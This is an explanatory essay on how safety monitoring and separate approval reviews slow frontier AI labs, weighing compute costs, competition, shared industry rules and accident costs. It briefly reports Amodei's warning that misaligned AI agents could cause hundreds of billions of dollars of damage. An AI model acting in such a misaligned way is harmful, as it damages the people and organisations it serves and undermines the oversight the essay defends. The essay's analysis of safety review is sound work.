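Some safety measures use computing power more than time. In 2026, OpenAI estimated that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run a model on the work it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, the company could therefore do about 17% less of that work (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83).

Monitoring has a real cost, especially in reinforcement learning, where models do an enormous number of tasks. But it runs alongside the research, so nobody has to wait for it unless it raises an alert. It would cost about the same whether researchers or a separate safety team managed it.

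### Competitors who don't wait

The main argument against any delay is that competitors will use the time. WPXI reported that when Amodei announced the November delay, he said only a few months separate the American companies from each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If a careful company falls behind, customers and talented staff may move to a less careful one. In a July 2026 letter that thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 1,224 employees of frontier developers wrote that each company faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

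This is a good argument against a long pause by one company, but a weak one against separate approval. Ten weeks waiting for approval would use up most of a three-month lead, while one week would use up about a twelfth of it. Hiring more reviewers could shorten the wait further.

The total delay also depends on what each approval holds up. If researchers start the next model while reviewers examine the last one, every model comes out a week late, but the delay doesn't accumulate. If each approval holds up the next model, the tenth model comes out ten weeks late. Approvals for training and internal use are more likely to hold up the next model than approvals for release, so the company should make sure those approvals have enough reviewers first.

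A leading company also has less to lose than the argument suggests. Amodei argues that Anthropic should compete at the frontier because its good practices push other companies to adopt them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi observes that a company can set that example from second place, and that Amodei accepts this.

#### Rules that apply to everyone

If every developer must meet the same safety standard, none loses ground to the others by meeting it. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, followed by an attempt at a global agreement. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis supported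 the idea.

Governments were less keen. The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up* reported that President Trump dismissed the risks and insisted that the United States must keep its lead over China. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The AI Futures Project has proposed that both countries pause frontier research for a couple of years and check that neither cheats. In *View*, Reed found the plan serious but compared it to a fairy tale.

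Shared rules are most useful for the delays that strict standards cause, which can last for months. A company can on its own prevent delays caused by a shortage of reviewers, by hiring more of them.

#### Accidents and repeated work

Accidents also cause delays and cost money. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to 12 months, misaligned AI agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose an accident would cost $200 billion and a month's delay would cost a company $2 billion. The delay would be worth it for society if it lowered the chance of the accident by more than one percentage point.

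The company might judge the delay differently. If it expected to pay only a tenth of the damage, the delay would have to lower the chance of harm by more than ten percentage points to be worth it financially. A separate reviewer who isn't judged on revenue can give more weight to the other nine tenths. Laws that make developers pay for the harm they cause would also help, by increasing the share the company expects to pay.

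Early review can even save time. Suppose a training run takes eight weeks, and a one-week review beforehand sometimes finds a fault that would force the company to repeat the run. The review saves time on average if it finds such a fault more than one time in eight. Reviewers who join after the run can't save this time.

A company could settle much of this argument by recording when researchers submit each request, when a reviewer starts on it, when the reviewer sends it back and when someone makes the decision. If most of the time went on waiting, the company would know to hire more reviewers or automate routine cases. If most of it went on fixing faults, removing the separate reviewer would save time only by letting those faults through.
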